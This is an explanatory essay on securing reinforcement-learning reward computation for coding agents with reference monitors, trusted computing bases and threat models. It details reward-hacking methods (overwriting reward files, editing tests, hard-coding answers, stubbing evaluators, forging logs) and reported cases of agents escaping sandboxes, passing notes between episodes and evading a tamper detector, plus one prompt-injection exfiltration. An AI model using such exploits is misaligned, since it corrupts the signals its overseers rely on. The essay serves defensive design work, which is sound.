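# Reference monitors and trusted computing bases applied to reward computation

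## Reference monitors, trusted computing bases and how a reward is computed

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting its weights to make the behaviour behind high scores more likely. For programming tasks, the score often comes from a grader, software that decides the verdict on an attempt by running tests against the model's code. The model can raise its score by doing the task, but if it can run programs in the same environment as the tests, it may also be able to raise its score by influencing the grading.

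Computer security has dealt with a similar situation since the early 1970s, when organisations began to let many people program one shared computer and could not vouch for all of them. Two ideas from that period also apply to training. A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every access by an untrusted program. The program must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. A trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of all components whose failure could break a security property. In training, the untrusted program is the model, and the property is the integrity of the reward, meaning that the recorded number should be the one an undisturbed grader would have produced.

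An example task is to add string slicing to the interpreter of a small scripting language, so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, which picks every second character, returns `"ace"`. The tests evaluate that expression and compare the result with a stored value, `"ace"`. The policy is the model in training, whose weights change with the rewards it receives. The agent is that policy using tools during one attempt at the task.

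### Subjects, objects and the monitor between them

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the reference monitor for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share a machine. The usual defence had been to put a barrier around the whole system and clear everyone inside it to the highest level. That defence fails against a hostile person who has a legitimate account. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), adds that the problem is harder because the user often "must program the system to accomplish his work". The same is true of an agent, which could hardly extend an interpreter without running code, so the defence has to work while hostile code is running.

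In Anderson's scheme, a subject is anything that can access something else, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can access, including data, programs, devices, memory and other subjects, since one program can stop another. An operation is what the subject does to the object, such as read, write or execute. A matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object lists the permitted operations in its cells. In the slicing task, the agent's row would allow reading and writing the interpreter's source code, and its cells for the hidden tests and the reward file would be empty. The grader's row would allow reading the source and the tests, and writing the reward file.

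The reference monitor is the notion that every access goes through a check against this matrix. The hardware and software that do the checking have to satisfy three requirements:

1. They must be tamperproof. If a user can alter the check, its later answers are worthless.
2. The system must always invoke them. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamperproof and small.
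3. They must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness somebody can assure. Otherwise nobody has a basis for certifying the system.

Anderson shows how a real machine failed on these points. On the HIS 635, a mainframe with the GCOS III operating system, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, which worked on the user's behalf with the register's check suspended. Even if the supervisor counts as the checking mechanism in such cases, GCOS III and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. Grading software can easily have the same weakness. For example, a test script that loads the agent's code into its own process runs that code with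 the script's rights.

The concept also depends on working hardware, protected communications, and positive identification of every user at all times, none of which it supplies. Identification matters for rewards because a program that finds a `1` in the reward file needs some evidence that the grader wrote it.

### The trusted computing base and five design principles

A report that MITRE wrote for the US Defense Department's Computer Security Initiative gave an early definition of the TCB as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". The term has since widened to include all the hardware, firmware and software on which the protection depends, so what belongs to the TCB varies with the property being protected. Calling a component "trusted" means only that the property depends on it, whether or not the component is trustworthy.

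For the slicing task, the TCB includes the test files, the program that runs them, the operating system and container software that keep the agent away from both, and whatever reads the final number. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) draws a boundary of this kind for agent benchmarks. It trusts the evaluation host, the operating system, the container software and its own checking components. It treats the agent, its workspace and any task code outside the grading boundary as untrusted. It trusts the grading procedure only inside that boundary and on validated inputs.

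A language model inside the TCB creates a security problem. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time can still be exploited the other 1% of the time. They are discussing deployed agents, where the model is a central part of what the user must trust. In training, the designer can avoid this problem by keeping the policy outside the TCB, unless the grader is itself a language model.

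Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder collected eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They offered the principles as warnings, so that a designer who finds a violation knows where to look harder. Five of the principles apply directly to grading.

Economy of mechanism is the principle that a design should be as small and simple as possible. An error that opens an unwanted path will not show up in normal use, because normal use doesn't involve that path. For example, a thousand honest attempts at the slicing task would not reveal that the reward file is writable. Someone therefore has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is feasible only if it is short.

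The principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a rule tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things tends to let something through unnoticed. A grader that follows this principle fails closed, meaning that it never counts an error or a missing result as a success. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build on their own earlier code, scores a step as zero if the build fails, if a test group runs fewer cases than it declares, or if grading exceeds its time limit.

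Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder include access during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They are also skeptical of systems that store the result of an earlier check to save time, and they require such systems to update that result whenever someone's authority changes. An agent's authority changes when its working time ends, but a background process it started earlier may still hold the old rights.

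Open design means that the protection should work even against an attacker who knows how it works. The secrets should be keys and passwords, which are easier to guard. In the slicing task, the closest thing to a key is the hidden data (expected answers and held-out test inputs). The protection should not depend on keeping the grader's layout secret.

Under least privilege, each program has only the rights it needs for its job. This limits the damage a mistake can do and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. One way to grant such narrow rights is through capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name an object and grant a specific right to use it.

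### One episode, from set-up to weight update

An episode is one attempt at one task, from a fresh environment to a recorded reward. Zheng and colleagues model it as a fixed sequence: set-up or reset, the agent's work, handoff, computation of the outcome, collection of the reward, and release of logs and feedback. Training adds a weight update. Several of these stages are visible on disk in Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks.

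Set-up starts a container from an image that the task's author defined. For the slicing task, the container holds the interpreter's source, and the agent gets a written instruction. Data can already pass from the grader's side to the agent at this stage, because the agent can read anything the author left accessible. In runs from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 came across a full reference implementation among the task's files and used it for their answers. Claude Opus 5 found its copy in the grader's test file and disclosed this in its final report.

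The agent then edits files, runs commands and reads the output, including the output of any tests it runs itself. It can also get information over the network. In one task in Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of terminal tasks, the agent must group telecom records that belong together. Zheng and colleagues describe a run in which the agent found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden labels and submitted groups copied from them, receiving a reward of 1.00. Data can also pass from the agent to the grading stage, because a changed configuration file, a build cache or a running process can still be there when grading begins.

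At the handoff, the grader receives the candidate, which is the part of the agent's work to be graded. The candidate may be a single declared file or a patch. If the grader runs in the agent's container, the candidate is in effect everything the agent has touched.

Harbor then grades the work by copying the task's tests into the container and running a script there against the agent's workspace. The grader can learn little about an interpreter without running it, so it has to execute the agent's code. It passes the test expression to that code and reads back the answer. If the code runs with enough rights, it can also open the file that contains the expected answer, `"ace"`. *Multi-step SWE* prevents this by running the agent's code as an unprivileged user, which can neither read the expected outputs nor write the reward file, and by terminating the agent's processes before computing the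 reward.

A Harbor test script must then record the result by writing a number, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, to a file in a fixed directory, which the framework reads. According to Harbor's documentation, the original Terminal-Bench instead used a parser to turn the printed output of the test command into pass or fail. To forge a result in Harbor, an attacker would need a way to write to the file, whereas a parser lets any code that can print during the tests send input to the component that sets the score.

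Release sends logs, scores and feedback onward, and the agent may see them in a later interaction. If the reset before the next episode is incomplete, leftover files may also reach the agent.

In training, the reward finally reaches the optimizer, the program that changes the weights. A common method samples several attempts at the same task and compares them. If attempt $j$ of $n$ earned reward $r_j$, its advantage is

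$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

and the optimizer moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_j A_j \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{j,t} \mid \text{context}),$$

where $y_{j,t}$ is the $t$-th token (word fragment) that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produced in attempt $j$. Practical methods add scaling and limits on the size of a step. Suppose that eight agents try the slicing task, seven fail honestly, and one overwrites the reward file with a 1. The mean reward is 1/8, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of 7/8 and each honest failure has −1/8. The update makes every token of the cheating attempt more likely, among them the command that overwrote the file.

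Some methods assign credit more finely. *CodeLift* (2026) splits an attempt at the points where the agent tested its own work, scores the code at each point with the same hidden tests used on the final patch, and gives the tokens in each segment their own advantage.

### Doing the task, tampering with the reward, gaming the tests

An agent can get the reward in the slicing task by extending the interpreter so that slices work on any string. It can also write a 1 into the reward file, or edit the test so that any answer passes. Or it can leave slicing unimplemented and add one rule that makes the interpreter return `"ace"` when the input is exactly `"abcdef"[::2]`.

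Writing to the reward file and editing the test are reward tampering, which means raising the reward by influencing how the system computes or records it. The special rule is specification gaming, in which the candidate literally satisfies the acceptance conditions without doing the intended task. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) credits essentially this definition to Krakovna and colleagues. The term "reward hacking" commonly covers both tampering and gaming.

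An access matrix can rule out the overwritten file but not the special rule, because the agent needs write access to the interpreter to do the job and used no other right. Hiding the stored answer would not help much either, since anyone who understands the expression can work out `"ace"`. A better test would help, for example one with slices that the agent has not seen. *Multi-step SWE* describes a real case close to this one, in which agents build an interpreter for the scripting language Lua. Some of the test programs are correct only if they halt with an error, so an agent that built an `assert` which accepts everything would fail those tests even though all the other programs ran through. Access control does not establish semantic adequacy, which is whether an accepted result means that somebody did the intended task.

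Papers draw the line between tampering and gaming in different places. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates exploiting a misspecified reward from interfering with the process that computes it. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) treats tampering as an advanced form of specification gaming. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divides tampering into types and classes one of them, interference with the reward function's input, as a form of gaming in which an intact function receives false input.

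In one real borderline case, a theorem-proving task that Zheng and colleagues analyse, the agent's patch switched off the proof checker's own verification step and then "proved" the goal with an invalid term. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch in isolation, applied the patch as the rules allowed, and awarded 1.00. The case is borderline because the patch arrived by the authorised route but changed what the check meant. It is probably most useful for a designer to ask which repair would have worked, and here the repair is to restrict what a patch may contain. Formal integrity models, which are rules about which data may influence which other data, address this kind of flow.

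Reading hidden data is also hard to classify, because an agent that reads held-out inputs and then hard-codes the answers has first broken a confidentiality rule and then gamed the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark that lets agents view, edit and run every file in their working directory. It counts hard-coding answers, submitting a program that looks them up in the test file, and editing the tests all as reward hacking. It also withholds a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

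EvilGenie and the setting that Zheng and colleagues study are both benchmarks, so a wrong score misleads whoever reads the results but does not change the model. In training, a wrong score changes the policy, which then produces the next batch of attempts. Benchmarks can show that a route to a wrong score exists and that current models sometimes take it, but not how fast training would reinforce the behaviour. Their headline percentages also do not always measure frequency. Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking in 314 of 456 trajectories (69%), but they had selected these from more than 31,000 public runs, and the set includes exploits that people elicited on purpose. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is more relevant to training because it is a testbed for studying how reward hacking emerges under reinforcement learning and generalises. One of its prompts gives the model a solution file and a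 test file and asks for edited versions of both, so there is no boundary between the agent's work and the grader.

The vocabulary of the two fields lines up roughly as follows.

| Security concept | Counterpart in reward computation |
|---|---|
| Malicious user who must program the shared machine | Agent that must run code to do its task |
| Subjects | The agent, the candidate's running code, the grader |
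| Objects | Workspace, hidden data, grader files, reward record |
| Reference monitor | The check on every access to hidden data, grader and reward record |
| Trusted computing base | Everything that must work for the recorded reward to be the grader's own |
| Economy of mechanism | A grader and reward reader short enough to inspect |
| Fail-safe defaults | No reward without an explicit, valid pass |
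| Complete mediation | Checks at every stage, from set-up to release |
| Open design | Grading that holds up even if the policy has learned how it works |
| Least privilege | An agent that can write to its workspace and nowhere else |
| Unauthorised modification | Reward tampering |
| No direct counterpart, since every access was legitimate | Specification gaming |

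## Deciding what to assume about the policy

Before filling in the agent's row of an access matrix, a designer has to decide how the policy might behave. If it only makes honest attempts and sometimes breaks a file by accident, a read-only flag on the tests is enough. If it may use any right it holds in whatever way raises the score, the flag offers little protection, because a program with administrator rights can clear it. A threat model records this decision. It lists what an attacker can do, which components the designer trusts, and which attacks the design is not guaranteed to stop.

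*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) gives a full threat model for coding benchmarks. Its framework, SplitBench, runs the agent's finished work in one environment and keeps the expected answers outside it. The paper explains the framework using the slicing task from the DeepSWE benchmark. Unlike a benchmark score, a training reward changes the model, so a threat model for training has to add a few things to the paper's.

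### Writing the threat model

Houlamy and colleagues assume that the agent's code can take over the environment that runs it and act as any user there, including the administrator, so they don't count file permissions inside that environment as a defence. *Multi-step SWE* assumes the code can do less, since it relies on permissions to protect the answers. Either choice can be reasonable, but the second adds the task's whole container image to the TCB, including every permission setting and privileged program in it.

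The attack also continues after the agent has stopped, because the grader has to run the modified interpreter. The agent's code can then print a fake success report in the format the grader expects, or produce output that crashes the program reading it.

SplitBench assumes the attacker knows everything about the grading except the hidden data and any randomness behind the test inputs, because a benchmark's published material can turn up in training data or on a site the agent may visit. The assumption also suits training, because the same grader scores the policy repeatedly and each reward carries some information about what that grader accepts. Habits that fit the grader can spread even if the policy never reads its code.

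Separate episodes can also cooperate. In evaluations at OpenAI, agents used the shared credentials of a package mirror (a local server for software downloads) to build a message board and pass notes between runs. All episodes in a training batch come from the same or nearly the same weights, so it seems safer to treat them as a single attacker than as many independent ones.

SplitBench trusts containers and virtual machines to enforce their configured boundaries. It also trusts the benchmark's authors and their grading code, but not the way benchmarks usually execute that code. It trusts its own components too, but attacks on them are in scope, so a malformed file that breaks its parser counts as a flaw in SplitBench.

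For the slicing task in training, the result might look like this:

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Power inside the container | The agent's code can do anything, as any user |
| Power after the agent stops | Its code runs whenever the grader runs the interpreter, and can return any output |
| Knowledge | The task, the grading code and the format of the reward file, but not the stored answers or the seed for random inputs |
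| Communication | Every allowed site, and other episodes through those sites |
| Trusted | The kernel and container software, the author of the tests, the grader's own process, the program that reads the reward |
| Out of scope | Unknown bugs in the kernel, hardware timing channels, misuse of an allowed site, solutions the model has already memorised, a special rule that returns `"ace"` |

The last two rows deserve the most suspicion. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that capable agents have escaped containers and found new bugs in virtual machines, but they assume that people will patch such bugs. That assumption is safer for a weak model than for one that is learning to find bugs. They do keep misconfiguration in scope, so an escape through an exposed host service or a missing network rule still counts as a failure of the design. Their exclusion of misused services is more of a problem,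 because the message board went through a service the agents were allowed to use and so falls outside what SplitBench is meant to stop. Anything on the out-of-scope list can still lead to a wrong reward, so someone has to deal with it by other means.

### Why the attacker needs no intention

Calling the policy an attacker may suggest a model that plots against its trainers. The threat model doesn't need one. Suppose the policy makes a single choice. With probability $p$ it tampers, and otherwise it attempts the task honestly. Tampering earns a reward of 1 with probability $s$, an honest attempt earns 1 with probability $q$, and everything else earns 0. The expected reward is

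$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,q.$$

If one adjustable number $z$ sets the probability, through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the slope that training follows is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(s-q).$$

Training makes tampering more common whenever $s$ is larger than $q$. The formula doesn't depend on the model's goals or on whether it understands that it is cheating. A real policy makes thousands of choices per episode, so this is only a sketch, but it shows what a designer can change.

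A fully reliable exploit gets a push proportional to 0.1 on a task where honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, and ten times that on a task nobody can solve honestly. A working boundary sets $s$ to 0, which makes the slope negative as long as honest work sometimes succeeds, so training discourages exploit attempts. If $p$ is exactly zero, there is no push, because the optimizer can't reinforce something the policy never tries.

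Computer security has long ignored motive in the same way. An operating system's kernel must handle any request from a program safely, whether the programmer was malicious or careless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper with the same lead author as the report by Christodorescu and colleagues, applies this approach to language models. The earlier report treated the model's inclusion in the TCB as a difficulty. The position paper instead treats the model as an untrusted component outside the TCB and relies on the surrounding system to enforce the rules. It makes no assumption about whether the model is already misaligned, prone to reward hacking, or backdoored in its weights. Better-behaved models would reduce the load on the defences, but the security argument should hold for any model.

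The paper's argument is partly historical. Attackers repeatedly got past defences built into image classifiers, and they have continued to do so with language models with little extra effort.

The case studies in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concentrate on outside attackers, though. In one of the eleven, somebody hid an instruction in a code file that Claude Code, a programming agent, was going to read. The agent collected secret keys from the user's machine and sent them out with `ping`, a network command it could run without asking for approval. The outsider attacked the user by misdirecting the model. In training, the agent's own behaviour can corrupt the reward measurement without any outsider, and the victims are the people who rely on that measurement. The paper does allow for this case, because it applies its requirements whatever the cause of a forbidden action and names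 the model as a potential attacker of the TCB.

This difference makes some of the work easier for a trainer. A deployed agent takes requests in ordinary language, so its permissions have to change with the conversation. The paper describes writing these access policies as an open research problem. The author of a training task knows in advance that the agent needs the interpreter's source and should not touch the reward file, and can write the access matrix once. But training is harder to secure in another respect, because a policy gets thousands of scored attempts, while the outsider in the case study had to get a text in front of the model and hope it worked.

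### What models have done unprompted

The formula does not specify how large $p$ is when training begins. If current models never tampered on their own, a trainer could perhaps wait and watch for tampering.

The ImpossibleBench benchmark gives agents programming tasks whose unit tests contradict the written specification. An agent can't pass these tests while following the specification, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat. Houlamy and colleagues recount that some agents passed by modifying the tests. Others overloaded comparison operators, which means they redefined "equal" for their own objects so that a check on a wrong answer would come out true.

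METR, which evaluates frontier models, observed a model that took the scorer's already calculated answer from Python's call stack, the record of which functions are currently running. In another METR test, a model replaced the evaluator with a stub that accepts every submission. Both tricks would work on the slicing task if the grader loaded the agent's code into its own process or left its files writable.

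In the largest known case, in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations exploited vulnerabilities in the package mirror, got around the network controls, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The evaluations ran with reduced safeguards on the model. Houlamy and colleagues say the agents were searching for material related to their tasks.

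All of these are evaluations, not training runs. They show that $p$ is above zero for some current models before any further training on the task in question, but they don't provide a frequency that a trainer could use. ImpossibleBench deliberately sets $q$ to zero, so its pass rate probably overstates how often the same agent would cheat on a task it can solve. The July agents were working on attack tasks, where breaking into systems is close to what they were assigned to do.

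Even infrequent tampering matters over a long training run. At one attempt per thousand episodes, a run of 100,000 episodes contains about a hundred attempts, and training reinforces each one that succeeds. Graders also often have flaws that a policy could exploit. BenchJack, an automated auditor that attacks benchmarks, reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular ones without solving their tasks. That result concerns $s$ rather than $p$, since people built the auditor to cheat, but it suggests that $s$ is close to 1 for many graders now in use.

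### Removing the motive instead of the means

A reference monitor removes the agent's means of tampering. The main alternative is to design the learning so that the agent gains nothing by tampering, even where it can. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues prefer this alternative because they do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to scale indefinitely. It may work for a while, but a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

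Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a broader argument in 2022. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's observations fit two hypotheses equally well: that reward is the number on the box, or that it is whatever number the camera reads. A capable agent would find it worthwhile to test which is right, for instance by holding a card with a higher number in front of the lens. Once it learned that the card works, it would have reason to secure the camera against everyone, including its designers. They assume an agent that forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, plans rationally under uncertainty, has no strong built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis, and loses little by running the test.

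One reply is that a policy shaped by gradient updates need not plan for future reward, since it may only have habits that past rewards reinforced. This weakens the prediction for current language models, but it doesn't help the grader much, because habits alone are enough for the slope described above. Everitt and his co-authors give the other reply, which is to build an agent whose objective is something other than future reward.

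#### Judging the future by the present reward function

Write $S_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta^R_t$ for the reward function installed at that time. An ordinary agent choosing at time $k$ tries to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta^R_t).$$

It can raise this sum by improving the states or by changing the function that will judge them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses a change of one index:

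$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta^R_k).$$

The agent uses the reward function installed today to evaluate all future states. If it edited the slicing test so that anything passes, the interpreter still couldn't slice and would fail today's test, so the agent would gain nothing from the edit.

These details change how agents behave in a small grid world where the intended task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The installed reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent walks past a user, who corrects it. Some tiles also flip the reward settings. An ordinary agent sets the rewards for both rocks and diamonds to positive and collects everything. An agent that uses the present function and foresees that a correction would change its own later actions avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. It protects a faulty function even though it is not trying to inflate its reward. An agent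 that plans as though its later selves will keep today's function neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds. The guarantee for this last agent holds only if the reward function does not itself affect the world directly and depends only on states. It also covers only changes to the function. An agent can still feed an intact function false input, which calls for separate remedies, such as computing the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world.

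It is hard to see how to apply this to a language model in a container without reintroducing the boundary. The agent in the theory simulates future states and scores them with a function it holds, whereas the optimizer in ordinary training uses whatever reward it receives. To imitate the second sum, a trainer would have to score the final state with the grader as it was before the episode, which requires keeping a copy the agent can't alter.

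#### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) change the feedback instead of the planning. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one, $a$. A supervisor gives an approval score for the other, the query $k$, and training updates the policy only on $k$. If $a$ tampers with the feedback, the inflated score goes to $k$, which did not cause the tampering.

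Suppose that tampering adds an offset $c$ to the true approval $\delta(s,k)$ in state $s$, and that the offset does not depend on the query. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]
= \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last term can be split because $a$ and $k$ are independent. The final factor is zero for any policy because probabilities sum to one. So the tampering drops out on average, even if the supervisor can't recognise it.

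In the experiments, an agent collects apples in a simulated 3D room. The distance between two blocks in the room encodes the agent's feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes and earned a mean true return of 1.0. Those trained with the decoupled policy-gradient method tampered in 6% and earned 13.7, and those trained with decoupled Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, tampered in 12% and earned 11.9. An agent whose reward didn't pass through the blocks also disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by bumping into them, and earned 14.8. Part of the gain over standard reinforcement learning comes from scoring each action by approval instead of by later rewards, because the policy-gradient agent that did this without decoupling tampered in 18% of episodes.

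The independence assumption is hard to satisfy for code. A supervisor can rate "move left" without anyone moving left, but a grader can rate a patch to an interpreter only by running it, so the query runs where the feedback is produced. A patch that forges its own test result corrupts the score that the update will use. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption fall outside their assumption, and that no method can learn under arbitrary corruption.

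#### Screening each experience

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turn the idea of judging by present values into a filter on training data. Whenever a new experience brings a reward that the agent's learned reward model did not predict, the method makes two copies of the learner. One trains for a while with the new experience and the other without it. A frozen estimate of return, built from the present reward model and value function, scores both resulting policies. If $\hat J$ is that estimate, the experience enters the training data only when

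$$\hat J(\text{policy trained with it}) \;\ge\; \hat J(\text{policy trained without it}).$$

If the estimate is never off by more than $\epsilon$ for either policy, the filter rejects every experience that would lower true performance by more than $2\epsilon$.

They tested it on four grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, with ten random seeds each. The ordinary learners hacked the reward, while the filtered ones performed close to the level of an agent trained on the true reward. With filtering, training on the control tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. None of the tasks involved a language model.

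The ablations are more informative about where the protection comes from. The method needs a starting set of experiences without any hacking in them. In the grid world experiment that varied the size of this set, removing it entirely made the filter no better than the ordinary learner. Without the filter, an agent using a frozen reward model fitted to the clean data matched the true-reward agent in five of the seven tasks. In a task where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the filter worked only with a world model whose predictions the bucket could not distort. A failure in the starting data, the evaluator or the world model would corrupt the reward, so all three belong in a TCB. The agents in these tasks had no actions that could reach the evaluator's code or the stored data, but a coding agent might have them.

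### Whether "adversary" is the right word

One can object that all this describes an ordinary optimization problem in the language of warfare. The policy is trained to find behaviour that scores well, and it does. If overwriting a file scores best, the people who defined the score made a mistake, and the model has not betrayed anybody. In practice, someone who thinks in terms of attackers will keep patching holes by hand while the search for new ones grows stronger each year, and may never ask why cheating scored higher than doing the task.

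This description is right, and the slope $p(1-p)(s-q)$ is one way to express it. But the security vocabulary is still useful, because knowing that a system optimises something doesn't tell a designer how to test the parts around it, whereas calling the system an adversary implies that a defence should be judged against behaviour that developed in response to that defence.

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples to detect tampering, and had it penalise and end any episode that looked like tampering. When tested on an agent that had never trained with it, the detector stopped 98% of episodes and missed none in which the agent tampered. They then trained a new agent with the detector in place. This agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Although nobody would call this apple-collecting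 agent malicious, a designer who had treated it as an adaptive attacker would have predicted its behaviour better.

The objection is stronger for repairs, because access control can only lower $s$, and sometimes the problem is $q$. Suppose whoever wrote the slicing task had mistyped the stored answer as `"acf"`. Every correct interpreter would fail, and training could reinforce only attempts that read the stored answer, edited the test or forged the result. A tighter boundary would stop the tampering but leave a task from which the agent could learn nothing. It helps in that case to let the agent report that the test is wrong, with evidence that someone can check, and to reward a correct report more than a forged pass.

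## Listing and shrinking what the reward depends on

The threat model for the slicing task lists what its designer means to trust, such as the container software and the program that reads the reward, but the reward may depend on much more. To find out, the designer can work backwards from the number the optimizer receives. One program read that number from a file, another wrote the file, and the program that wrote it used tests, libraries, settings and an operating system to produce its result. Each of these components belongs to the TCB if a fault in it or a change to it could alter the recorded score.

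Settings are easy to forget. An environment variable that sets where Python looks for libraries can change the verdict, just as an edited test can.

A component can be in the TCB even if the agent can't reach it. The program that passes scores to the optimizer is always in the TCB, for example, but it usually runs on a machine that the agent can't reach. The components that need work are the ones that the reward depends on and the agent can change.

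### The slicing task under four designs

A test script can load the agent's interpreter into its own process or run as a separate process in the agent's container. The grader can also copy the finished source into a fresh container and run both the tests and the interpreter there. In a fourth design, a judge stays outside every environment that runs the agent's code, sends in the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, and compares the output with `"ace"`.

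The table uses the threat model's assumption that the agent's code can act as any user in a container where it runs. In the table, a component is trusted if it could produce an undeserved pass. A broken library could also mislead training by making a correct interpreter fail, but an agent gains nothing by failing its own tests.

| Component | Tests in the agent's process | Tests in the agent's container | Tests in a fresh container | Judge outside |
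|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Trusted, exposed | Trusted, exposed | Trusted, exposed during the tests | Not trusted |
| Test runner | Trusted, exposed | Trusted, exposed | Trusted, exposed during the tests | Trusted, out of reach |
| Libraries | Trusted, exposed | Trusted, exposed | Trusted, exposed during the tests | Only the judge's own are trusted |
| Operating system kernel | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
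| Log parser | Trusted, reads output the agent can forge | Trusted, reads output the agent can forge | Trusted, reads output the agent can forge | Trusted, reads only the interpreter's answer |
| Reward file | Trusted, exposed | Trusted, exposed | Trusted, exposed during the tests | Trusted, out of reach |
| Collector | Trusted, out of reach | Trusted, out of reach | Trusted, out of reach | Trusted, out of reach |

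The list is equally long in the first three designs. Moving the tests out of the agent's process removes the easiest attacks, such as reading the expected answer from memory, but an agent with full rights in the container can still edit the test runner. A fresh container discards whatever the agent changed before the handoff, including any replaced shell or poisoned library. But the interpreter still runs there and can attack the test runner and the reward file while the tests run. Only the outside judge shortens the list, because it separates running the code from judging the result.

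A fresh container is still a large improvement. Zheng and colleagues examined 419 exploit episodes from 178 benchmark task packages to determine which ones each kind of isolation would have prevented. Grading in a separate environment would have closed routes such as exposed hidden data, agent control over the grader's files, undeclared inputs and forged scores in 82% to 95% of the affected packages, depending on the type of route. It would not have helped with graders that accept a crash as a pass, or with tests that fail to capture the task. These figures cover only exploits that agents had already found, so they probably overstate the protection against a policy that keeps searching after the usual routes are closed.

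### The trusted base of a real training run

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report in *Avalon-M1* how they protected the rewards in an actual training run. They trained a language model with 120 billion parameters in 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with its own grading. In every episode, a lead agent could call in up to eight specialist agents. All of them shared the same weights and file system, and a single collective reward applied to every token they produced.

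The agents had an administrator's shell in a sandbox built on gVisor, which handles a program's system calls in its own kernel instead of passing them straight to the host. They couldn't set the clock or inspect other processes, but they could rewrite almost any file, including the compilers, the system libraries, the grading inputs and the program the platform used to run its commands. Zarov and colleagues therefore decided to trust nothing inside the sandbox. Their trusted base consists of the gVisor kernel, the server that holds each environment's reference answers, and outside services such as the proxy that filters network traffic.

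Hash checks run inside the sandbox can't reliably detect tampering with the sandbox's own tools. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when a file changes, but the program that computes it sits in the same sandbox, and an agent that can replace a compiler can replace that program too. Uploading a clean checker doesn't help, because the agent controls the shell that starts it and can put the original files back while the checker runs. Each checker added inside the sandbox also adds an exposed component to the TCB.

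They also considered building and grading the work on the environment server, which would make tampering in the sandbox irrelevant. But the agent's code would then run next to the reference answers, with network access, on a machine that all sessions share. The last column of the table holds only if the judge never runs the agent's code. If it does, grading outside the sandbox can be worse than grading inside it.

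The design they chose does not fully follow their rule. After set-up, the server fetches a listing of the compilers and graded inputs, including when each file last changed, and compares later listings with it. An agent can reset a file's modification time, but the system also keeps a change time, which the agent could forge only by setting the clock. The listings come from ordinary tools in the sandbox, such as `find`, so by the inventory's criterion `find` is in the TCB. The listing covers the tools' own directories, so it reveals a clumsy replacement of one tool. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a coordinated replacement of several. They haven't seen agents do this, and they keep a log of every tool call outside the sandbox, where a search would find the suspicious writes.

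Hidden tests also enter the sandbox when grading starts. For tasks with such tests, the run was closer to the table's second column than to its last. One test runner read a reward file that the agent could have planted.

### Proofs and the small kernel that checks them

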